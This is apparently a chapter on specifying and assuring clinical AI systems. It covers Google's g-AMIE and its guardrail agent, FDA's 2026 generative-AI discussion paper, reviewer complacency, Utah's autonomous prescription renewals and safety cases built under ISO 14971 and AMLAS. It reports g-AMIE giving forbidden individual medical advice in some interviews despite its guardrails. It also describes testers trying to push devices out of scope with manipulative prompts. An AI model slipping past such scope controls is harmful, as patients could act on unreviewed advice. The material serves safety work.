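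Developers can also limit a model's scope by restricting which other systems it connects to. An AI scribe that is not connected to the prescribing system may write "start amoxicillin", but it cannot send the prescription. Anthropic applies this principle to equipment that acts on the body without a person approving each action. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce limits such as the maximum dose.

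An interface can do little to limit the meaning of what people type. Replacing Kneeward's text box with a menu of 30 questions would eliminate nearly every out-of-scope request, but patients could not report a symptom that the menu omits. Free text is therefore worth keeping in a product that has to catch warning symptoms, even though it allows out-of-scope requests.

### Guardrailed AMIE

The Google system mentioned earlier combines several of these layers. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system for diagnostic conversations. Vedadi and colleagues built a restricted version, g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history by text chat but must not give individual medical advice. They define this as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a medicine, test or referral.

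The system first collects the patient's history, then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and finally summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. During the second phase, it updates a private list of likely diagnoses at every turn. The model therefore repeatedly produces content that the patient must not see, and the controls have to withhold it.

g-AMIE's system prompt instructs the model to avoid individual medical advice. A separate guardrail agent, also a language model component, checks each reply before it goes out. Its instructions contain the definition of medical advice and many examples, and the researchers refined them on conversations labelled by medical students. If the agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn. After the conversation, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A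 primary care physician reads and edits both in a purpose-built interface, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restriction. The first group was 20 primary care physicians, most with less than five years' experience. The second was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who had been in practice longer on average. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one with g-AMIE and with both groups. The supervising physicians did not know who had conducted each interview, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

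| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, by automated rating | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after supervision | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

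g-AMIE's interviews were also more thorough, covering 64% of the warning signs that examiners thought an interviewer should ask about, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Supervising g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to scope limits. Even with a prompt and a dedicated guardrail agent, g-AMIE gave individual advice in 6 of 60 interviews. With so few interviews, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 20%. The physicians broke the same restriction in 17 interviews, perhaps because they normally tell patients what they think. The trial compared the complete system with clinicians, so it cannot separate the effect of the guardrail agent from that of the prompt.

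The comparison probably favours g-AMIE, because the clinicians were not used to working by text or under a rule that differs from normal practice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The patients were actors who knew not to expect a diagnosis, although their scripts told them to ask about one. Real patients who have waited a week for an appointment may push much harder for a diagnosis.

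The supervising physician's final approval did not reliably improve the results. The supervisor's edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93% of the g-AMIE scenarios, and made it worse in 22%. Raters approved of the supervisor's decision in only half of the scenarios. Although the interface can ensure that a physician sees the message before the patient does, the physician may still not review it carefully.

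The definition of medical advice also needs an exception for emergencies before anyone uses such a rule with real patients. Read literally, the definition would stop the system from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, because that recommendation is tailored to the patient. A physician might not review the case until an hour later, which may be too late.

### After a refusal

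When the other layers block an answer, the patient must still receive a response. This fallback is the last layer, and the developer should write it as carefully as the system's other answers.

A product can first try to rewrite the blocked answer, as g-AMIE does. This keeps the conversation going, but the last rewrite may also fail, so the final fallback has to be fixed text that the model cannot alter. For Kneeward, this text should explain that the app cannot answer the question and give the helpline number, without implying anything about the symptom. A patient who asks about tingling fingers and reads "I can only help with your knee" may conclude that the tingling does not matter.

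A good fallback also reduces the harm from the filter's mistakes. If the refusal includes the helpline number, the 19 patients whose questions were in scope can ask a nurse instead of getting no help. If Kneeward received 1,000 requests a week, its 67 refusals could add nearly ten helpline calls a day.

The fallback must still work when the model is unavailable. The model maker's service may fail, the account may be suspended, or a check may take too long to return a result. If a scope check fails, Kneeward should withhold the answer and show the helpline number. The emergency classifier should run on a separate service so that an outage at the model maker does not disable it, and the emergency number should stay on the screen even when the whole system is down.

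Kneeward should also screen for emergencies before it applies the scope filter. Suppose the husband who borrowed his wife's account types that he has had chest pain since breakfast. A scope filter would correctly refuse his message, because he is not the patient and the question is not about a knee. Kneeward should send him the emergency message instead.

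## Specifying autonomy and the human role

Developers often promise that "a clinician remains responsible" for what their system does. A hospital then knows whom to blame after an error but not what the clinician has to do beforehand, so nobody can test the promise.

Suppose a group of general practices uses software that prepares 300 repeat prescriptions a day for blood pressure medicines, and one doctor has an hour to approve them, or 12 seconds each. The doctor is responsible for all 300, but nobody can check a patient's kidney function and other medicines in 12 seconds. A usable specification would rule out this arrangement.

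| Question | An answer that somebody can check |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | The duty doctor, or a named deputy who is also licensed to prescribe |
| What, and when? | Every proposed renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| With what information? | The proposed renewal beside the patient's original record, including recent blood pressure and kidney results, allergies and other medicines |
| With how much time? | At least 90 seconds per renewal, so no more than 40 an hour |
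| What can the reviewer do? | Approve, change or refuse the renewal, or suspend the software |
| What if nobody responds? | After one working day, the deputy receives the renewal. After two, a receptionist phones the patient. The software never sends a renewal by itself |

At 90 seconds each, 300 renewals take seven and a half hours. The practices might decide that the software is not worth buying, or that a doctor should see only some of the renewals, but they would at least make that decision openly.

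The reviewer needs the original record because a summary written by the software cannot show what the software left out. The rule for what the software does when the reviewer does not respond needs the most thought, since waiting can also harm a patient. Holding a prescription renewal is safe only while the patient still has tablets, so the software should prepare each renewal at least ten days before the tablets run out.

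Human review may not work even when it is carefully arranged. The physicians who supervised Google's g-AMIE had a purpose-built screen, but their edits made the diagnosis worse in 22% of scenarios. A developer who relies on human review as a safety control has to test the reviewer and the software together.

### FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for public comment by 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether FDA has legal authority for the approaches it discusses, according to FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Formal guidance could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices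 in 2019 and took years to follow it with key guidance.

The paper ranks the risk of each software function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, which FDA divides into four levels. The table's example of supervised action is invented, and the other examples are FDA's.

| Level | Example | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Decides what to do, if anything |
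| Action-directing information | Advice to a patient to seek emergency care | Decides whether to follow the advice |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | An order for a blood test that a clinician has to approve | Approves or stops the action |
| Fully autonomous action | A prescription for antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Nothing before the action |

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives several of the discussion paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions,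 prescribing antibiotics for strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Kneeward, the invented knee-surgery assistant, takes no action by itself. It would still rank fairly high, because a patient with a blood clot who does not receive the emergency message could die.

FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A developer therefore cannot move a product to a lower level just by softening its language.

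The paper also asks whether a function is riskier when its users are less able to spot a mistake. Such users include patients, and perhaps generalists doing work usually done by specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this question resembles the US decision support criterion on independent review. Hall Render adds measurements and laboratory tests, whose errors even an expert may be unable to detect from the result alone.

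In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) likens the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, arguing that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more probable. This comparison holds only if the products are equally accurate. Suppose one product makes a dangerous error in 2% of cases and a clinician catches half of these, so errors reach patients in 1% of cases. Another acts alone and makes a dangerous error in 0.5% of cases. The autonomous product harms fewer people, yet FDA's framework would rate it as higher risk. The activity axis measures how many chances people have to stop an error, but a developer also has to measure how often errors occur and how often reviewers catch them.

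### Broad and open-ended use

A generative device may accept any question, perform several tasks and answer the same question differently on different days. FDA suggests assessing such a device much like a doctor, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. Examiners test doctors on a range of skills rather than on every case they might meet, supervisors watch them at work, and assessment continues afterwards.

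For devices, the first stage would be benchmarking with large sets of tests that involve no patient care. The company would test the finished product, including its prompts and guardrails, because testing the foundation model alone would not be enough. The paper lists ten elements to choose from according to the product's purpose and risk. Three cover safety, four cover clinical proficiency, two cover how well performance is maintained across patients and conditions, and one covers the behaviour of agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

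The element closest to the scope statement is "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". Testers would try to push the device out of scope with manipulative prompts, emotional pressure and long conversations. A device would also fail if it refused too much. Similarly, a device that decides when patients need urgent care could fail by referring too few or too many. FDA would judge a conversation by how it could realistically unfold, because one that begins with general information can end in instructions.

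Clinical confirmation would follow, in one or more of five forms:

- running the device on inputs from past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live clinic but its outputs do not affect care
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of the device's answers in real cases
- a prospective clinical study, which FDA would not require for every device

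When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel or with "a median clinician in practice". Assessors, including any that are language models, should be independent of the company.

Lenz makes the most important criticism of this plan. A company normally derives its pass marks from its design inputs, the written requirements for the product. The paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary, and Lenz argues that this question should come first. That seems right, because a broad test of competence does not define a device's scope.

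Covington notes that the paper also does not settle which generative products count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the existing US device classes.

Its questions extend well beyond the two axes. These are some of the main ones:

| Subject | What FDA asks |
|---|---|
| Competency (question 7) | Is this the right approach to review before marketing? |
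| Clinical confirmation (11 and 12) | How should a company choose a method and a sample size? |
| Timing of evidence (18) | Could FDA accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for stronger monitoring afterwards? |
| Automated supervision (20) | Could AI agents do some of the monitoring? |
| Changes (22 and 24) | Which changes can a company handle internally, and how should it respond when a supplier alters the foundation model? |
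| Master files (25) | What would make it worthwhile for model makers to give FDA confidential information that device companies could then cite? |
| Agents | Do autonomy and the use of other software call for extra oversight? |

Innolitics thinks question 18 matters most and favours the trade, because a study before launch tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. The company sells monitoring and regulatory services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Lenz, who works at a law firm that advises device makers, says FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

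The consequences of the trade also depend on the device's autonomy. Monitoring may reveal a fault before it hurts anyone if a clinician reviews every output, but if the device acts alone, patients may already have been harmed by the errors that monitoring finds. FDA could reasonably accept more uncertainty about a supervised device than about an autonomous one whose errors would be equally serious.

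### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Patients, health care providers and device companies responded.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model companies, supports the two axes but says that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on them. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that under a grid, a small difference in how a company describes its product can lead to a much heavier burden, and that companies will then design products to fit the category boundaries instead of to address the risk.

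These requests are in tension because clear criteria tend to create sharp lines. FDA could ease the conflict by using clear criteria to place a product on the grid and gradually increasing the evidence required across it. The Chamber wants something like this, where the grid informs risk management and evidence but isn't a new classification system.

The Chamber also opposes treating every function for patients as higher risk. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. That distinction is fair, and a specification that names the next human reviewer would make the difference clear. The Chamber's argument is weaker for a product like Kneeward, whose users may act on an answer before any clinician sees it.

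The Chamber wants evaluations to test a system on specific tasks under its stated intended use, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It rejects the word "competency" because a general verdict could imply humanlike ability.

Provider groups focused on responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because they believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, also called for manufacturer accountability, along with joint federal and state sandboxes.

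The providers' argument is convincing for the model but much less so for the human review of its output. A manufacturer can measure how often its software proposes the wrong dose, but only the hospital decides whether a doctor has 90 seconds or 12 seconds to check each proposal. The specification should therefore state the minimum staffing and review time that the manufacturer's safety evidence assumes. A hospital that provides less would be using the product outside its scope. If the manufacturer states no minimum, it could not fairly blame the reviewer for missing an error.

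The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, but its policies are more specific about autonomy. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the AMA's governing body adopted policies in summer 2026 calling for regulations that require any use of AI in health care to be physician-led. Taken literally, that would exclude autonomous devices such as IDx-DR, which already gives a result without a clinician reading the images, however well they performed. Such an exclusion is hard to reconcile with risk-based oversight. "Physician-led" could also mean that physicians set the rules and handle the exceptions. In that case the policy, like the statement "a clinician remains responsible", is too vague until somebody writes down what the physician does.

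Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt whether the FDA has the authority to regulate devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### When reviewers stop checking

MHRA reports that workshop delegates in the UK's AI Airlock expected users to check a product less closely as it proved reliable, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch. The agency concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. The arrangements described so far assume that reviewers will stay equally careful over time.

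This was the delegates' judgement, and the Airlock did not measure a decline, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a scribe makes a significant mistake in one note out of 100, and a doctor writes 20 notes a day. A doctor who checks every note carefully will find a mistake about once a week. After a month of finding almost nothing, reading more quickly feels sensible and saves a lot of time. If the product is more accurate, reviewers find mistakes less often and have even less reason to check carefully.

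Human oversight could decrease in two Airlock products. The makers of DeepX AI, a skin lesion classifier, explored reducing clinicians' confirmation of its results in stages under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), an advance agreement on which changes need no new review. Oversight of NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts discharge summaries, could decrease without a plan as staff get used to good drafts. The planned reduction is easier to defend because someone can require evidence before each stage and reverse the change if results get worse.

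Workshop participants considered two indirect signs of how carefully people review an output, the time they spend on it and how much they edit it. Both are easy to record, but neither is reliable alone. Review time may fall because staff have learned where to look, and it can overstate attention when a doctor leaves a note open while doing something else. Editing may fall because the product has improved.

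A more direct method is to plant errors. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to check that screeners are watching. A hospital could put known mistakes into a few drafts and use software to remove them before the drafts reach patients' records. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The hospital could repeat the test every quarter and compare the results with review times. Staff should know about the tests. The planted errors should resemble the product's real ones, because otherwise the catch rate will be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch real errors.

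The specification should also say what happens when reviewers start missing more errors. For example, if the catch rate falls below 70%, the hospital could halve the number of drafts per reviewer or suspend the function. Clinicians in the Airlock acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription, so performance should be compared with current practice rather than perfection. Participants also preferred to combine the frequency of errors with their severity, so that missing one wrong dose would count for more than missing ten spelling mistakes.

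### Prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews patients' existing prescriptions, with physician review removed in stages. News reports at the launch described a list of about 190 common medicines that excluded injections and drugs for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could issue renewals in that class without that review. The software was to refer uncertain cases to a physician. The state may have changed these terms since.

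On FDA's activity axis, each class of medicine would move from supervised to fully autonomous action after 250 reviews. The list of medicines works well as an exclusion because software can check it perfectly. But some risks depend on the patient. Ramipril, a common blood pressure medicine, can harm an unborn child, so a renewal that was safe last year may be unsafe for a patient who has since become pregnant. A specification for this kind of system needs to require it to ask what has changed and always refer certain answers to a physician.

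A physician review of 250 renewals can reveal a common fault, such as a misread dose field, but is likely to miss a rare one. If physicians found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

A count alone is therefore a weak reason to remove the reviewer. The specification should set the number of errors that would stop the move to the next stage. It should also require enough reviews for the harm involved, which might be 250 for an antihistamine and several thousand for a blood thinner. Physicians should keep reviewing a random sample after the software begins to act alone, because otherwise the evidence would end just as the risk increased. Results from such a pilot should be broken down by class of medicine,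 because thousands of good renewals for allergies would provide little evidence about blood thinners.

### Licensing AI like a practitioner

Some doctors would extend this staged approach to all clinical AI. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a blog repost, describes a proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by the physician Eric Bressman and colleagues for a pathway similar to the licensing of doctors. The FDA's discussion paper cites another licensing framework, by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

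One argument for licensing is that approval for a fixed purpose suits open-ended products poorly. A general clinical assistant may face thousands of different problems, and a separate application for each would take decades, leaving patients without its help in the meantime. Medicine has already solved this problem for doctors. New doctors pass examinations that sample a wide field, practise under supervision, and gain independence one procedure at a time as the hospital grants further privileges. The hospital can withdraw a privilege, and assessment continues throughout a doctor's career.

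Supervised practice would also produce evidence that offline tests cannot, such as how the TORTUS guardrails perform in real consultations. Under licensing, assessment would continue after the system enters use.

But examinations work for people partly because their abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can explain the treatment of heart failure will almost certainly know not to treat anaphylaxis with aspirin, a treatment Llama 3 suggested in 2024. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but a model's good average score still gives less assurance about an untested task than a doctor's would.

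A supplier can also replace a foundation model overnight, whereas a doctor remains the same person, so it is unclear who holds the licence after the change. One faulty version could make the same mistake on the same day in every hospital that uses it, which no individual doctor can do. Supervision depends on human attention, which Airlock participants expected to fade. The threat of losing a licence affects a doctor's behaviour directly but can affect software only through the company that makes it.

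Organised medicine has its own objections. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the AMA in March 2026, proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Another resolution, quoted by Awesome Capital (2026), called on the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI and its effect on the profession. Doctors have a financial interest in who may practise medicine, but their safety concerns may still be valid.

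Approval for a fixed purpose can also work better for language models than its critics suggest. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol, but UpDoc cannot help with anything outside that function.

The most useful part of licensing is the gradual widening of privileges, which does not require a general licence. A developer could write each privilege as a separate intended purpose, with its own exclusions, reviewer, pass mark and conditions for withdrawal. Renewing an antihistamine would be one privilege and renewing a blood thinner another. Some evidence could count towards both, such as tests of whether the software reads medical records correctly, but success with the antihistamine would not by itself permit the system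 to renew the blood thinner. This would be slower than granting a general licence, but it would let a hospital look up what the system is currently allowed to do, who checks it and what would end that permission.

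## Turning the specification into a safety case

A specification records how a system should behave. Before patients use the system, its developer also has to show that it behaves that way and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes how safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

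*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on US defence department principles, proposes a single top-level claim for every AI system. The claim begins "While operating within its defined scope" and covers intended outcomes and unacceptable risks. For a language model, that wording could create a loophole. If Kneeward told a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, the developer could answer that the app was outside its scope then, so the claim still held. A safety case for a language model therefore has to treat leaving the scope as a hazard and show that the developer has controlled it.

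### From scope to hazards to requirements

Device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, the standard that defines reasonably foreseeable misuse. They first write down the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identify hazards, estimate the risk of each, and add controls where the risk is too high. They check that the controls work and have not created new hazards, judge the total remaining risk, and keep collecting information after release.

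The standard distinguishes between a hazard, the situation in which it can hurt somebody, and the resulting harm. A falsely reassuring answer about calf swelling is a hazard. A patient with a blood clot who reads that answer is in a hazardous situation. The harm occurs if the patient delays treatment and the clot reaches the lungs. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

A developer can find many hazards by asking what could go wrong with each line of the scope statement. Each hazard then needs a safety requirement that somebody can test.

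| Line in Kneeward's scope statement | Hazard | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Explains normal recovery but does not diagnose | A reply tells a patient with a blood clot that the swelling is harmless | No reply says that this patient's symptom is harmless |
| Answers only from the hospital's advice sheet | The hospital changes its advice on blood thinners but not the sheet | Kneeward stops answering if nobody has re-approved the sheet within six months |
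| Excludes patients whose surgeon gave different instructions | A patient puts full weight on a leg that the surgeon told them to protect | Staff can suspend an account within five minutes, leaving only the helpline and emergency numbers |
| Closes access 12 weeks after surgery | A patient reports a fever and loses access before the reply arrives | The closing screen shows both numbers |

This method mostly finds faults in the software, so a developer also needs a list of what patients do. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) includes one for text conversations in outpatient care, with 21 risks in six groups. Its developers combined five existing patient safety frameworks, then had clinicians refine the result through rounds of structured voting. Four of the groups concern how patients communicate, from accidentally leaving something out to making something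 up. For Kneeward, the list could suggest the case of a patient who has stopped taking a blood thinner and is embarrassed to admit it.

A risk estimate has to follow every step from hazard to harm. Suppose 2,000 patients a year use Kneeward at one hospital (all figures here are invented). Twenty develop a clot in the leg, and 12 of those report the swelling in the app. The emergency and same-day classifier misses 1 in 20 such messages, or 0.6 a year, and the language model's reply describes the swelling as harmless in half of those cases. The result is 0.3 dangerous replies a year, or about one every three years.

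An output check that blocks four in five of these replies would reduce the figure to 0.06 a year, or one in every 33,000 patients. A single hospital might never see such a reply, but a manufacturer that supplies 50 such hospitals should expect three a year, so the manufacturer has good reason to do this calculation too.

Like MHRA, ISO 14971 ranks design first and warnings last among controls, and it puts protective measures in between. Kneeward's fixed messages are a design choice, the output check is a protective measure, and the notice saying that no clinician is reading is a warning.

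Developers should not count bad outputs as injuries, as evidence from Kenya shows. *From model failure to system harm* reports that reviewers in 16 primary care clinics found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. The tool also fully removed an existing risk in 118 of the 1,469 encounters, so an average effect close to zero could include some patients it helped and others it harmed. A hazard log has to record benefits and harms separately, because a benefit to one patient does not control a hazard to another.

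### DCB0129 and DCB0160

In England, two NHS standards require this process to be documented. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. They cover more than medical devices, so an AI scribe that falls outside device law still needs a clinical safety assessment. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management.

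The manufacturer produces a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The hazard log is a working table with a row for each hazard, listing its causes, possible effect on patients, controls, the evidence for those controls, and the risk score before and after the controls are applied. The safety case report presents the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough to release. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes one of the agency's own assurance schemes, in which the agency must review and sign off all three documents before it authorises release.

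The deploying hospital does its own assessment because the manufacturer cannot know local conditions. Kneeward's manufacturer might lower the risk score for a leaking wound because patients can phone a helpline. The hospital has to check whether anyone answers the helpline at night, and raise the score if nobody does.

In *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, the training company Safehand reports that people interpret the log's "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns in many different ways, and that how to interpret them comes up on all of the 25 or more courses it runs each year. If one company scores the initial risk before counting the helpline and another scores it afterwards, a hospital cannot compare their logs.

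The current versions date from 2018, and their legal force is changing. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". The agency's more detailed account, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, says only that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards. Parliament has since created stronger powers. An amendment in force since July 2025 changed the duty to "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT suppliers. Future revisions of the standards will probably use both powers.

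Those revisions are under way. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* records a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and the agency plans to publish a response with its proposed approach. Eleven focus groups in 2025 found that the standards lacked requirements for governing AI and that enforcement was too weak. They wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products.

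*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out one difficulty with AI, which is that the same input can produce different outputs. It proposes adding evidence about a model's explanations to the hazard log and safety case. This could help with a classifier that highlights part of a scan, but it is less useful for a language model, whose stated reasons may not be its real ones. For Kneeward, a simpler first step is to send each test message many times and record the worst answer as well as the usual one.

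### The six stages of AMLAS

"Recognise every message about chest pain" is a clear enough instruction for a nurse, but a machine learning team has to turn it into training examples and numerical targets, and can lose the safety intention in doing so. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for keeping track of that intention. The method was developed at the University of York, mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment. The classifier that screens Kneeward's messages fits this description, but the language model that answers them does not.

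| Stage | The work for Kneeward's classifier | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which part of the system's safety depends on the classifier, given the helpline and output check behind it | Safety requirements allocated to the classifier |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into targets for accuracy and for robustness to misspelling, slang and vague wording | Machine learning safety requirements and a review of whether they are valid |
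| 3. Data | Collect and label messages from patients of different ages and first languages | Data requirements with a justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
| 4. Learning | Train several classifiers and choose one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Have people outside the development team try to make it fail | Verification results and a log of the methods |
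| 6. Deployment | Connect it to Kneeward and run realistic conversations through the whole product | Integration test results and a log of expected errors |

Every stage also produces part of the safety argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's pedestrian detector, contains 34 pieces of evidence. Producing that many would be a lot of work for a small company with one classifier.

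The targets in stage 2 depend on the setting. For cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues would set acceptable rates of correct and false alarms based on what human experts achieve and how closely a clinician checks the output.

Stage 3 covers mistakes that a good test score can hide. In one example from the guidance, a model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on data from a group that was 93.6% male. In another, a model for reading retinal images made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from specialists who had discussed their disagreements than when they came from a majority vote among three specialists.

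The developers must not see the verification data. Otherwise they can fix the particular messages that fail without fixing the weakness behind them. If the classifier misses "my calf's gone solid", a developer who sees the failure may add that phrase to the training data, but the classifier will still miss "my leg's like a plank".

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct and leaves checking them to the safety case for the whole product. If the hazard log omits calf swelling, a team can complete all six AMLAS stages and still produce a classifier that ignores it.

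### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Many engineers draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the main parts as goals (the claims), strategies (how claims are divided), solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. Assumptions are statements taken as true without support, so a reviewer should examine each one closely.

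Context defines the terms in a claim. Hawkins gives the example of a claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the manufacturer has reduced every hazard as far as reasonably practicable. The claim then divides into one claim for each hazard in the log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

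A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. In the pump example, the hazard log left out allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused. The developer has to add the hazard and a new claim about it.

Some defeaters contradict the claim itself. If Kneeward calls a clot harmless during a test, the claim that it never does so is false. Others give a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, which engineers call undercutting. If the developer's own staff wrote all the test messages, Kneeward may still be safe, but the test results no longer give much reason to think so.

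Hawkins suggests five responses to a defeater. The developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, justify confidence in doubtful evidence, require a check during operation, or monitor for the problem. He recommends keeping a record of defeaters, even resolved ones, so reviewers can see what the developer considered.

### An argument for one prohibition

Kneeward must not tell patients that their symptom is harmless. The following argument for that rule uses invented results and the same figures as the risk estimate above.

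| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When patients use Kneeward 1.0 within its scope statement, the risk that it delays treatment of a clot by calling a symptom harmless is acceptably low |
| Context | The scope statement, the version numbers of all five components, and the hazard log entry for false reassurance. "Acceptably low" means no more than one dangerous reply per 30,000 patients |
| Justification | The hospital's surgeons chose this limit after estimating how often patients misread the paper advice sheet in the same way |
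| Strategy | Argue that the classifier catches most of these messages and that the output check catches most dangerous replies to the rest |
| Claim 1 | The classifier catches at least 95% of messages about a possible clot |
| Evidence for claim 1 | It caught 970 of 1,000 test messages, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96% to 98% |
| Claim 2 | The output check blocks at least 80% of replies that call such a symptom harmless |
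| Evidence for claim 2 | Testers switched off the classifier and collected 400 such replies. The check blocked 348, or 87%, with a confidence interval from about 83% to 90% |
| Assumptions | Twelve patients in 2,000 describe a clot to Kneeward, the model reassures half of those the classifier misses, and a patient who phones the helpline reaches a nurse |

If both components only just meet their targets, the estimate is one dangerous reply per 33,000 patients, which is within the limit. This argument becomes less convincing when someone looks for reasons it could be wrong.

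| Possible defeater | Effect on the argument | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test messages were clearly written, but patients write things like "leg like a balloon" | The evidence for claim 1 no longer supports it | Test again with messages that patients wrote |
| The check passes "most people have that at three weeks" | Claim 2 may be false for hints and comparisons | Rewrite the check and repeat the test |
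| A message vague enough to get past the classifier may also produce a reply that gets past the check | The two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied | Measure the check on messages that the classifier missed |
| The helpline has no staff one night | An assumption is false | The hospital reviews call records every week and suspends Kneeward if calls go unanswered |
| The supplier replaces the foundation model | The context describes a different product | Block the new version until the developer has repeated the tests |

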